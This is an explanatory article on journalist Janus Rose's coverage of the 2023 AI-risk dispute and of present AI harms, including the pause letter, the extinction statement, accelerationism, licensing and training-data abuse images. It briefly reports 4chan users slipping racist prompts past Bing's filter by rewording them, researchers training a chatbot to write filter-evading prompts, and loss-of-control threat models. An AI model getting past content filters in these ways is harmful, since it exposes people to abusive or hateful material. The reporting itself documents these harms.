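# Janus Rose on AI hype, extinction warnings and present harms

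## Who is Janus Rose, and what was the dispute over AI risk in 2023?

Janus Rose is a New York-based technology journalist who writes about how information technology, particularly artificial intelligence (AI), affects activists and marginalized communities. She was a senior editor at Motherboard, the media company Vice's technology section, when researchers worried about AI were publicly disputing which risks to focus on. Some feared that very capable AI could escape human control and cause human extinction. Others answered that such warnings flattered the companies building AI and drew attention away from harm their products were already causing. The dispute intensified in spring 2023 over two public appeals. That October, Rose sided with the critics of the warnings in an article about a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen.

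### Rose's career

Rose writes about "the impacts of information technology on resistance movements and marginalized communities", according to her biography at Aftermath, a site about video games. Her biography at Pioneer Works, a New York arts centre where she held a technology residency, also mentions privacy and human rights. She has also written for The New Yorker, The Intercept and Al Jazeera.

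Rose also wrote about subjects other than AI at Motherboard. Vice lists twelve articles under her name between October 2023 and February 2024. Seven are about AI, including reports on fake nude images of Taylor Swift and on child abuse material in a training dataset. The other five include one on Canada's plan to ban a hacking gadget and one on her search for the composer of a lost Weather Channel theme.

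In February 2024, Vice Media's chief executive told staff that the company would lay off several hundred people and stop publishing on Vice.com (Fortune, 2024). The company had filed for bankruptcy the year before. Rose wrote in a post that day that staff had received a tip that the whole site was about to disappear, and that Vice had then stopped them from downloading their email. She said she would write again once she knew "whether or not we're all fired" (quoted in Awful Announcing, 2024).

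She has since written for 404 Media, which four technology journalists founded. One of them, according to the site's publishing platform, Ghost, is Jason Koebler, Motherboard's former editor-in-chief. Her author page there lists nine articles. In the oldest, *You Can't Post Your Way Out of Fascism*, from the first weeks of Donald Trump's second term, Rose argued that posting about people in power is no substitute for organizing against them. The newest, from July 2026, covers a summer of Luddite gatherings. Judging by the headlines, none of the nine is about human extinction, so her Motherboard work is the place to look for her views on it.

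### The two camps

People in the 2023 dispute over AI risk fall roughly into two camps. The AI-safety camp prioritizes the danger of losing control of very capable AI, or of someone misusing it catastrophically. It worries most about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The AI-ethics camp prioritizes the harms AI causes now, such as discrimination, exploitation, surveillance and abuse.

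Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the AI safety camp to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if people built superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Engineers later turned that worry into technical problems such as reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. The AI ethics camp grew out of critical theory and the social study of technology. When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to look for the fault in the goal its engineers gave it, while ethics researchers look at the institutions that built and deployed it and at the old inequities it repeats on a larger scale.

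Ethics researchers argue that focusing on improbable catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is hurting today. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Safety researchers reply that a demand for "justice" gives engineers little to build.

In the research literature, though, the camps mostly ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score how far 3,536 papers from both fields engaged with the other. They found that 95.4 percent did not really engage. Only 32 papers were openly confrontational, and ethics papers were more likely to be so. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers and found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed inside one camp. Neither count includes open letters, Twitter or the press, where the 2023 dispute mostly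 took place.

Two movements close to the safety camp, effective altruism and longtermism, came up repeatedly in that dispute. Effective altruism uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. If the future could hold vastly more people than are alive today, even a small cut in the chance of extinction looks like an enormous good, and preventing an AI catastrophe becomes a top priority. The philosopher Alice Crary (2026), a critic of both movements, dates the word "longtermism" to 2017 and credits it to William MacAskill, a leading effective altruist. She says longtermists hope for a future in which humanity's digital descendants colonize the galaxies and live for billions of years.

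By early 2023 both movements had a reputation problem. Sam Bankman-Fried, their best-known donor, had just seen his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapse, and critics of AI-safety advocacy often brought him up. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the belief that all safety researchers are committed longtermists an oversimplification that persists because the camps do not talk to each other. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that works on present harms, takes long-term risks seriously but objects that the two schools of thought "receive outsized resources".

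### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the pause letter, on 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The institute is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not.

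The drafters gave their reasons as four questions, asking whether to let machines fill people's information channels with propaganda, whether to automate every job, "including the fulfilling ones", whether to build nonhuman minds that might replace people, and whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization". Propaganda and job loss do not require a machine smarter than a person, so the letter was not purely a warning of doom, though both its admirers and its critics often treated it as one.

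The letter proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. It said that decisions this important "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

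According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting experts such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Musk's signature drew suspicion because his foundation was a major donor to the institute, as Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted, and because he had helped found OpenAI before leaving on bad terms.

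The laboratories did not pause. In September 2025 the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. More than 134,000 people have signed the call. In July 2026 employees of several AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "pace" development, Fortune (2026) reported, although a policy advocate who had talked to many of them said they did not want a pause.

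### The "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The first research paper in the pause letter's notes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", from 2021. In it, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued against the rush to build ever larger language models, citing the environmental harm and the biases such models absorb. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings words together by probability, without understanding what they mean. The institute cited the paper as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. The four had made no such argument, and three days later they published a reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded.

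Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and had proposed some of them themselves. But they argued that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds overshadowed those recommendations (English text quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*). They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that disregards the actual harms of AI already in use: the exploitation of workers together with "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and pollutes public information, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

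Gebru and colleagues objected to hype because describing a program as a powerful mind leads people to trust its output and makes the program seem responsible for whatever goes wrong. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Gebru and colleagues therefore wanted companies to be required to disclose their training data and the design of their models, label synthetic media, and answer for what their products put out. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatized by filtering the output of AI systems, and artists whose work companies had taken. They rejected the letter's advice that society should "adapt", because they saw the race to build bigger models as a series of choices made for profit, which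 regulation could change.

The "Stochastic Parrots" authors overreached in one claim, that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter doesn't mention exploited workers or data theft. But the claim is less fair on propaganda and concentrated power, since the drafters asked about machine-made propaganda, proposed watermarks and liability, and objected to leaving decisions with unelected executives. The texts differ mainly in that the institute described propaganda and concentrated power as things society might yet allow, while the "Stochastic Parrots" authors described them as things companies were already doing.

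The institute answered its critics the same day. Asked whether it was fuelling hype, it said it assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was possible and nearer than many expected, but added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." AGI is a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. The institute also called present harms "deeply concerning" and said that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive". Mitchell was not persuaded by that kind of answer, and told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

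Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, a researcher cited in the letter, fits neither camp neatly. She had written about present and near-future AI as a contributor to existential risk. PC Gamer quotes her as saying that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to worsen dangers such as climate change.

### How Motherboard covered the letter

Motherboard took the critics' side. Chloe Xiang, then a reporter there, wrote its main article on the subject, Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. The article is not evidence of Rose's own views, but it is a good guide to how her publication saw the dispute some months before she wrote about it.

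Part of the mess in the headline was the signature list. Early versions included people posing as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and China's president Xi Jinping. No one from OpenAI had signed. Xiang then quoted several experts who criticized the letter's substance. Bender called it "dripping with #Aihype" and said that the risks had never been about "too powerful AI". Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face called it "essentially misdirection". Gebru pointed to the poorly paid African workers who had post-traumatic stress from cleaning up AI systems, and noted that a pause on models beyond GPT-4 did nothing about GPT-4 itself.

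Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, dismissed the letter's questions as "nonsense" but called loss of control and similar risks "valid long-term concerns". He objected that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" these concerns to divert attention from present harms. He also feared that alarm would lead companies to lock down their models, making security flaws harder for outsiders to find and fix.

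Xiang herself called longtermism "a kind of secular religion" that the Silicon Valley elite had adopted, but she also reported the other side. At a press conference, Bengio said that governments needed the six months to learn how to audit these systems, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that the current danger was losing control to "a bunch of unelected people in tech companies". Both were worried about concentrated power, as Bender and Gebru were, but Xiang found "hints of fear-mongering" in their remarks and complained that they offered no concrete measure beyond the pause. She did not mention the letter's proposals on liability, watermarking and new regulators, so her article did not show readers how much the two camps' demands overlapped.

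### The extinction statement and the accelerationists

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", as with dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed it.

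This time the signatories included the heads of the leading laboratories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. Meta's leaders did not sign. In the same release the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment", but none of these appear in the sentence people signed. The sentence also calls for no particular action, whereas the pause letter would have set OpenAI's work back six months. Some commentators suspected a public relations exercise, or a bid for regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain.

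The ethics camp repeated its March response. In Scientific American that August, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat. But Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, wrote that present harms and uncertain future ones both "warrant urgent attention". According to VentureBeat, she and Gebru had signed a statement on AI harms with researchers from Google DeepMind. In October the Future of Life Institute itself joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter asking for US policies against both kinds of harm.

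Another movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, calls for AI development to go as fast as possible. It arose in opposition to AI-safety advocacy, and its name is a play on effective altruism. One of its founders was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted under the name Beff Jezos. Its followers believe that unrestricted technological progress is the cure for poverty, war and climate change, and they call people who want to slow AI down "doomers" or "decels". They oppose the limits on AI companies that both the safety and ethics camps want. Andreessen's manifesto, the subject of Rose's article of 17 October 2023, came from this pro-speed side.

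## What does Rose say about AI doom and the people who warn of it?

Rose's fullest comment on AI doom is a few sentences near the end of Vice's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a ‘Saint’ in Unhinged Manifesto*. The rest of the article is mostly about Marc Andreessen, who is not a doomer. He thinks AI will save lives and that slowing it down will cause deaths. Rose links him to the people who fear AI by treating both as part of one Silicon Valley ideology that serves the rich. The two groups share some assumptions, and several people who warn about AI have helped to fund the companies building it. But Rose says accelerationists were behind the warnings, when they opposed them.

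### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Facebook, Airbnb and Lyft. On 16 October 2023 he posted "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay of about 5,200 words, on the firm's website. It opens with "We are being lied to", and the lies he lists include claims that technology destroys jobs, increases inequality and damages the environment. He argues that economic growth depends on technology, that free markets are the best way to develop it, and that AI is "a universal problem solver".

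Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". He also names "enemies", including sustainability, tech ethics and risk management, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. According to RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026), Andreessen was proclaiming himself a de facto spokesman for effective accelerationism, whose policy is to deregulate the technology industry, especially AI, nuclear power and nanotechnology.

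### Rose's argument

Rose begins by saying that research shows unrestrained technology is already doing harm, such as increasing inequality and enabling discrimination, and that Andreessen dismisses these harms as lies. He calls ethics and sustainability part of a "mass demoralization campaign" but never explains why he thinks they are bad ideas. She summarizes his answer to the problems capitalism has created as more capitalism.

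Her headline refers to Andreessen's list of "patron saints". One is Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who wrote the Futurist Manifesto of 1909 and co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto ten years later. Another is Nick Land, a philosopher of accelerationism better known for championing the anti-democratic "Dark Enlightenment". "Other futurist thinkers and artists exist," Rose remarks. She is struck that a major investment firm published the manifesto and that the mainstream technology press, as she sees it, repeated it "obediently and uncritically", though she finds none of this new or shocking in itself. The press was less obedient than she suggests. Fortune (2023), on the same day, called the manifesto "a tirade against collectivism, institutions, and risk management".

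Rose's main conclusion is that the manifesto's prominence gives more reason to treat e/acc, effective altruism and longtermism together as Silicon Valley's "official ideology". Her examples of prominent believers are Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then on trial for fraud, and Elon Musk.

Rose writes that effective accelerationists have propped up nonprofits and lobby groups that promote a vision of "AI safety" amounting to "an unregulated AI market" with billionaires in charge. She says "the same people" were behind "a recent letter warning of an apocalypse" caused by AGI, which society could avert only "by giving rich tech executives exactly what they want". She doesn't name the nonprofits, the lobby groups or the letter.

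Rose ends by quoting an article Timnit Gebru wrote for Wired. Gebru said it was no surprise that the field promised an "unimaginably great future" while turning out "products harming marginalized groups in the now". She wanted people to free their imaginations from both "a hypothetical AGI apocalypse imagined by the privileged few" and the "ever elusive techno-utopia" promised by Silicon Valley elites. An article about an optimist can end with a passage on doom because, for Gebru, the apocalypse and the utopia come from the same wealthy people. She sees both as being about an imagined future, while the harm is happening now.

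Ending this way puts Rose in the AI-ethics camp, and she quotes nobody from the AI-safety camp in reply. But she claims less about doom than her tone might suggest. She doesn't say that extinction is impossible or estimate how likely it is, and she doesn't argue that warnings make AI look more capable than it is. She complains of present harms in her own words, but leaves it to Gebru to contrast them with an imagined apocalypse. She herself accuses the people behind the warning of wanting something for rich executives.

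### Which letter did she mean?

Neither of the two famous appeals of 2023 fits her description well. The May extinction statement better matches the word "apocalypse", and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. But it is one sentence long and calls for no particular policy, so it could hardly have given executives "exactly what they want" unless they wanted attention. The March pause letter fits in that it was a letter, demanded immediate action and was signed by Musk. But it called for a halt to training the most advanced systems, new regulators and legal liability, and nobody from OpenAI signed it.

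A suspicious reader could still see how the pause letter might benefit a rich executive. The philosopher Émile Torres points out in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) that Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, four months after signing. A halt to models stronger than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI while newcomers caught up. If that was why Musk signed, though, he was seeking an advantage over other rich executives, who would have lost out.

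The phrase "the same people" is harder to defend. Andreessen's reasoning implies that a six-month pause would be a form of murder. In June 2023, soon after the extinction statement, he published an essay describing people who want AI regulated because of existential risk as part of a cult. Rose herself reports that he counts risk management among his enemies. An accelerationist who paid for warnings of an AI apocalypse would have been funding his opponents.

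Her passage would be more accurate if it said "effective altruists" instead of "effective accelerationists", since people close to effective altruism did found and fund organizations that warn about AI. But then the "unregulated AI market" would no longer fit, because the Future of Life Institute was asking governments to step in.

### The case for grouping the movements

Gebru and Torres have made a fuller case for grouping these movements together. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping schools of thought popular in Silicon Valley, including effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves. They argue that the seven share origins, and that believers can use the threat of extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects. Torres has since described effective accelerationism as an extension of the same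 group.

Even Ozy Brennan, a hostile critic, accepts part of this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk. Brennan compares Andreessen with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI research paused indefinitely because he expects AGI to wipe out humanity. The two disagree sharply about what to do, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will get very strange very soon, that AI will be a major factor in how it turns out, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan likens them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

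Torres's article for Salon also describes financial and personal ties between people who warn of AI doom and the companies building AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has called AGI "by far the biggest risk" of this century. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute and was one of the first to sign the pause letter. He was also an early investor in DeepMind and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Yudkowsky, the most famous doomer, helped found the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, in 2006 with the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Two future founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke there in 2010. Hassabis then asked Thiel for money, and Thiel invested $1.85 million. Sam Altman of OpenAI has credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI".

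The writer Molly White reaches a view close to Rose's through a different argument. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, she describes effective altruism and effective accelerationism as a "thin philosophical veneer" on "the industry's same old impulses". On that view, the two movements' disagreement about AGI matters little, because technology companies do what they would have done anyway and pick whichever philosophy suits them.

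Torres gives strong evidence that people who warn about AGI helped start the race to build it, but doesn't tie them to Andreessen's side. The same article contrasts doomers with accelerationists, and quotes Andreessen's line about murder to illustrate the accelerationist position. Torres also doesn't accuse the doomers of inventing the danger. Torres says many of them believed that somebody would build AGI eventually and that they were the best people to do it safely, and so they started the race "inadvertently". Torres objects that some of them now want policymakers to turn to them for the solution, and compares this to drilling a hole in a boat and then asking to be captain. This is the closest Torres comes to Rose's complaint about giving executives what they want, and it is a better objection because it doesn't require the warnings to be insincere.

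Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to enhance human beings or settle space. Worrying about AI also doesn't require the longtermist argument about trillions of unborn people, since most of those who worry expect dangerous AI well before 2100. Whether someone gives AI priority over climate change depends on whether they think it could kill everyone in 30 years. Brennan sees this as a disagreement about facts and says "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

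Brennan was writing about Torres and Gebru, but the objection applies more strongly to Rose, who not only says that the movements share a worldview but also credits one of them with organizations and a letter that belonged to its opponents. Brennan also notes that many people who work in technology, including on AI, have never heard of any of these ideologies, which makes "official ideology of Silicon Valley" hard to accept literally. But the movements' differences in doctrine don't rebut Torres's point about who paid for DeepMind and Anthropic.

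### Why people signed the pause letter

Rose's charge about motive can be checked against what some signatories said at the time. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through online forms. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

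Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. He valued the letter as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. "Doomsday is not upon us," he told Struckman and Kupiec. Others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", since any company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals.

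The signatories shared many worries with the AI-ethics camp, including misinformation, lost jobs, people growing attached to chatbots, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Gebru and her colleagues had attacked the letter for ignoring exploited workers, but Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol who signed it, was angry about the low pay of outsourced content moderators. These workers spend hours a day looking at traumatic material without psychological support. A few signatories did fear extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it has even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

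No signatory that Struckman and Kupiec heard from thought society could leave AI entirely to the free market, which is hard to reconcile with Rose's description of a campaign for an unregulated market. But the sample is only a few dozen people and may not be representative. About three quarters of those contacted didn't answer, MIT is heavily represented, and people tend to describe their own motives favorably. The answers also can't establish the motives of Musk, or of the institute's staff and donors, who had more influence over the letter. The interviews show that the signatories willing to talk were a mixed group with mostly public-spirited reasons for signing the pause letter. They provide no evidence about the executives who signed the extinction statement two months later.

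### Altman's licences

The best evidence for Rose's charge is the testimony that one of those executives, Altman, gave to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, the month he signed the extinction statement. He warned that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". VICE's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’* reported that he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for AI models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". He wanted a new agency that could grant and revoke the licences, as well as safety standards and independent audits. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether he would support such an agency, Altman said, "Yes, we'd be enthusiastic."

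Rose's article doesn't mention Altman, and none of the articles that Vice and 404 Media list under her name has a title about him. Motherboard was openly suspicious in its report on the hearing, describing Altman's proposal as a card from "the big tech lobbying handbook". Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, but new rivals may not be able to. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Motherboard that OpenAI and Google could use licensing to slow such rivals down. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which "companies pick and choose what they want to be held accountable for". Altman's plan left out copyright and the disclosure of training data, which senators had raised and which could have cost OpenAI a good deal.

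Tom Wheeler is a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he recalled that broadcasting licences came with conditions meant to encourage competition and a diversity of voices. Over time, the industry got those conditions weakened or removed, and the licences came to protect their holders. He expected AI licences to protect the largest developers in the same way, and to miss the smaller open-source models that anyone can download and modify.

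But Wheeler supported much of the plan, calling it "two-thirds of the right idea". He agreed that AI needs standards and a specialist regulator to enforce them, but he wanted the standards to apply to every provider, whereas Altman's licences would cover only the most capable models. That limit makes it harder to explain Altman's proposal as simple self-interest. A high enough threshold would spare small companies and put the burden on OpenAI itself. Licensing would hinder competitors only as they approached OpenAI's level, or if the regulator set the threshold too low.

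### What a motive can prove

Even if Altman did hope to gain from licensing, that wouldn't show he was wrong about the danger. Fire is dangerous even though companies that sell smoke alarms profit from fear of it. An interest is a good reason to give someone's word less weight and to look for evidence from people with less to gain, such as Yoshua Bengio, an academic who signed both appeals.

There is also some evidence that Altman was sincere. In 2015, before OpenAI had a product to sell, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Legg called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind. Both men may still have had a commercial motive in 2023, but they had evidently held the belief for years. Altman later sounded more optimistic. In November 2023 he said he didn't think humanity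 would go extinct, and in 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. A cynic could conclude that he dropped the fear once it stopped being useful, but he may also have changed his mind.

The argument from motive applies equally to people who say AI is safe. Andreessen invests in AI and profits if governments leave it alone, as Rose recognizes. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven. If doom were simply good for business, both men would have had every reason to promote it. And if a financial stake discredits Altman's alarm, it also discredits their reassurance, so looking at motives doesn't settle how dangerous AI is.

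Motive matters much more in deciding who should write the rules. Riedl warned against believing that only AI companies know enough to draft them, which is sound advice whether or not the companies are right about extinction. Rose's sentence about "giving rich tech executives exactly what they want" is persuasive as the same kind of warning. A government could take the risk of extinction seriously and still refuse to let Altman design the licence.

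## Which present harms does Rose report on, and what response does she favour?

Rose and her colleague Jordan Pearson wrote *Generative AI Is a Disaster, and Companies Don't Seem to Really Care* for Vice eleven days before her article on Andreessen. They complained that technology companies were releasing AI tools without working safeguards, and Rose repeated that complaint several times over the following winter. In her Motherboard articles, she mostly holds companies responsible. Her later articles, for 404 Media, are more often about people who refuse to use AI tools.

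### Image generators "without safeties"

That week, users of Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which ran on OpenAI's DALL-E model, had found that it would draw SpongeBob flying a plane into the World Trade Center. Motherboard tried it and got Mickey Mouse holding an assault rifle and Disney characters as guards at Abu Ghraib, the Iraqi prison where American soldiers abused detainees. One sticker made with a new tool in Meta's Messenger app showed Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, bent over naked.

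Rose and Pearson found many of these pictures hilarious and not very harmful. Stella Biderman, a researcher at the AI research group EleutherAI, told them the question was "who, if anyone, is harmed". A silly sticker probably hurts nobody if the recipient asked for it. Violent images could do harm if people kept seeing them without looking for them, and so could realistic images that might be used as revenge porn. Rose and Pearson also gave a worse example than the stickers, in which users of the forum 4chan were mass-producing racist propaganda with Bing and got past its filter by slightly rewording their requests.

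Microsoft told Motherboard that it had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time, and that it was adding filters. The company had recently laid off its entire ethics and society team. Meta sent a stock statement saying that any such system might produce inappropriate results, and did not answer a question about its safety practices.

Biderman also said that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, because a primary school and an adult artist need different things from it. Rose and Pearson agreed that blocking everything anyone might call unsafe is effectively impossible, but they thought the tools lacked "even the most obvious defenses against misuse". They compared the argument that racists will use whatever tools they can find to "guns don't kill people, people kill people", except that here "the guns are being sold without safeties".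 Companies still have reason to add safeguards that won't stop the most determined users.

Microsoft then blocked prompts related to the September 11 attacks, according to *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. Biderman's question about who is harmed was hard to answer consistently. The database, which uses AI to label press reports, classed some reports on Meta's stickers as actual harm, some as a hazard and some as neither. Filters also remained easy to evade. In January 2024 Rose reported on researchers who had trained a chatbot to write prompts that got past the filters of ChatGPT and two rivals.

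### Child abuse images in a training dataset

Rose reported a much graver harm in Motherboard on 20 December 2023. Researchers at Stanford University had found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B, a dataset of links to five billion pictures from the internet. Developers had used LAION's data to train Stable Diffusion, one of the most popular image generators. The victims were the children in the pictures, and anyone who downloaded the dataset could find those pictures again. Image generators also put other children at risk. *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes an earlier report by the Stanford Internet Observatory, which found that open-source generators could produce realistic material that helps people exploit children sexually.

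Rose wanted to know why nobody had caught this sooner. Abeba Birhane and Sasha Luccioni, who had studied LAION's datasets, were not surprised. Luccioni said that few people want to do the dull work of checking data, and that a dataset this large is nearly impossible to filter. Deleting the images comes too late for models that have already learned from them. Developers can adjust a finished model to avoid harmful output, but Luccioni wanted them to rethink how they collect data. Birhane suspected that the private datasets of OpenAI, Meta and Google were "much worse". She couldn't confirm this without an audit, but her suspicion is a good reason to let auditors in.

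404 Media (2024) reported that LAION withdrew the dataset and later put a cleaned version back online. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that another dataset, NudeNet, contained nearly 680 images known or suspected to be child abuse or other harmful material among its more than 700,000 pictures. Researchers use NudeNet to build tools that detect explicit content, so they had been working with abuse images.

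Rose was less careful about the finding a month later, when she wrote that researchers had found over 3,000 abuse images in data used to train "almost every major AI system on the market". The Stanford researchers had found about 3,000 suspected images, and outside experts had confirmed a third of them. Luccioni had spoken only of image generators, which excludes many major systems, including chatbots.

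### A campaign robocaller

On 12 December 2023 Rose wrote in Vice about "Ashley", an AI voice that telephoned voters for Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania. (Rose misspelled Daniels's first name and wrongly said she was running for the state legislature.) The company behind it, Civox, said Ashley had already contacted thousands of people. Ashley told them it was an AI, but Civox predicted that most Americans would soon talk to such a system "whether they know it or not".

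Rose called the prospect horrifying, although she didn't identify any voter Ashley had misled. In her account, human phone bankers, who earned $16.35 an hour on average, have the most to lose. Daniels's campaign argued that a bot would spare such workers from exploitation, and noted that Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign had used prison labor to make calls. Rose replied that a bot would also spare campaigns from hiring anyone, which she called "sort of the whole point".

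The calls also posed some risk to voters. Associated Press reporter Ali Swenson found in *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* that Ashley described Daniels's positions accurately but gave false information when the conversation went off topic. No rules directly covered the calls, according to the Inquirer's *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI political campaign caller*.

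A clearer case of harm came within weeks, when many voters got a call before the New Hampshire primary in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote. The Federal Election Commission still declined to write new rules before the 2024 election, GZERO Media reported. California and North Dakota do require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, according to WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*.

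### Deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

Rose's most detailed article on the law appeared in Vice on 16 January 2024. Scammers were selling things with AI clones of celebrities, such as a robotic Taylor Swift offering free cookware, and fake nudes had become a problem in high schools. Members of Congress had proposed the No AI FRAUD Act, which would give everyone a property right in their own voice and likeness. A similar Senate bill, the NO FAKES Act, had followed a viral song that imitated the rapper Drake.

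Rose asked whether these bills would help anyone who isn't famous. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who represents victims of online harassment, told her that the No AI FRAUD Act was written mainly to protect celebrities' property rights. A company that uses a celebrity's face without permission to sell products may be worth suing because it has money, but someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate usually wants to humiliate her and has little money to pay damages. Ordinary victims would also have to show that the fake injured them, caused them severe distress or was sexually explicit.

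The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also criticised the NO FAKES bill. It warned that the bill could let record labels acquire performers' voices and use them to avoid paying living musicians, which it thought especially perverse in a law meant to protect artists. Rose objected to the bills because Congress was trying "to regulate a symptom of a larger problem", namely companies building huge systems out of scraped data with no robust protection against the results. Goldberg wanted action against the apps that exist only to make such images and the stores that sell them. She also wanted search engines to stop leading people to these products, and an easy way for victims to get images removed.

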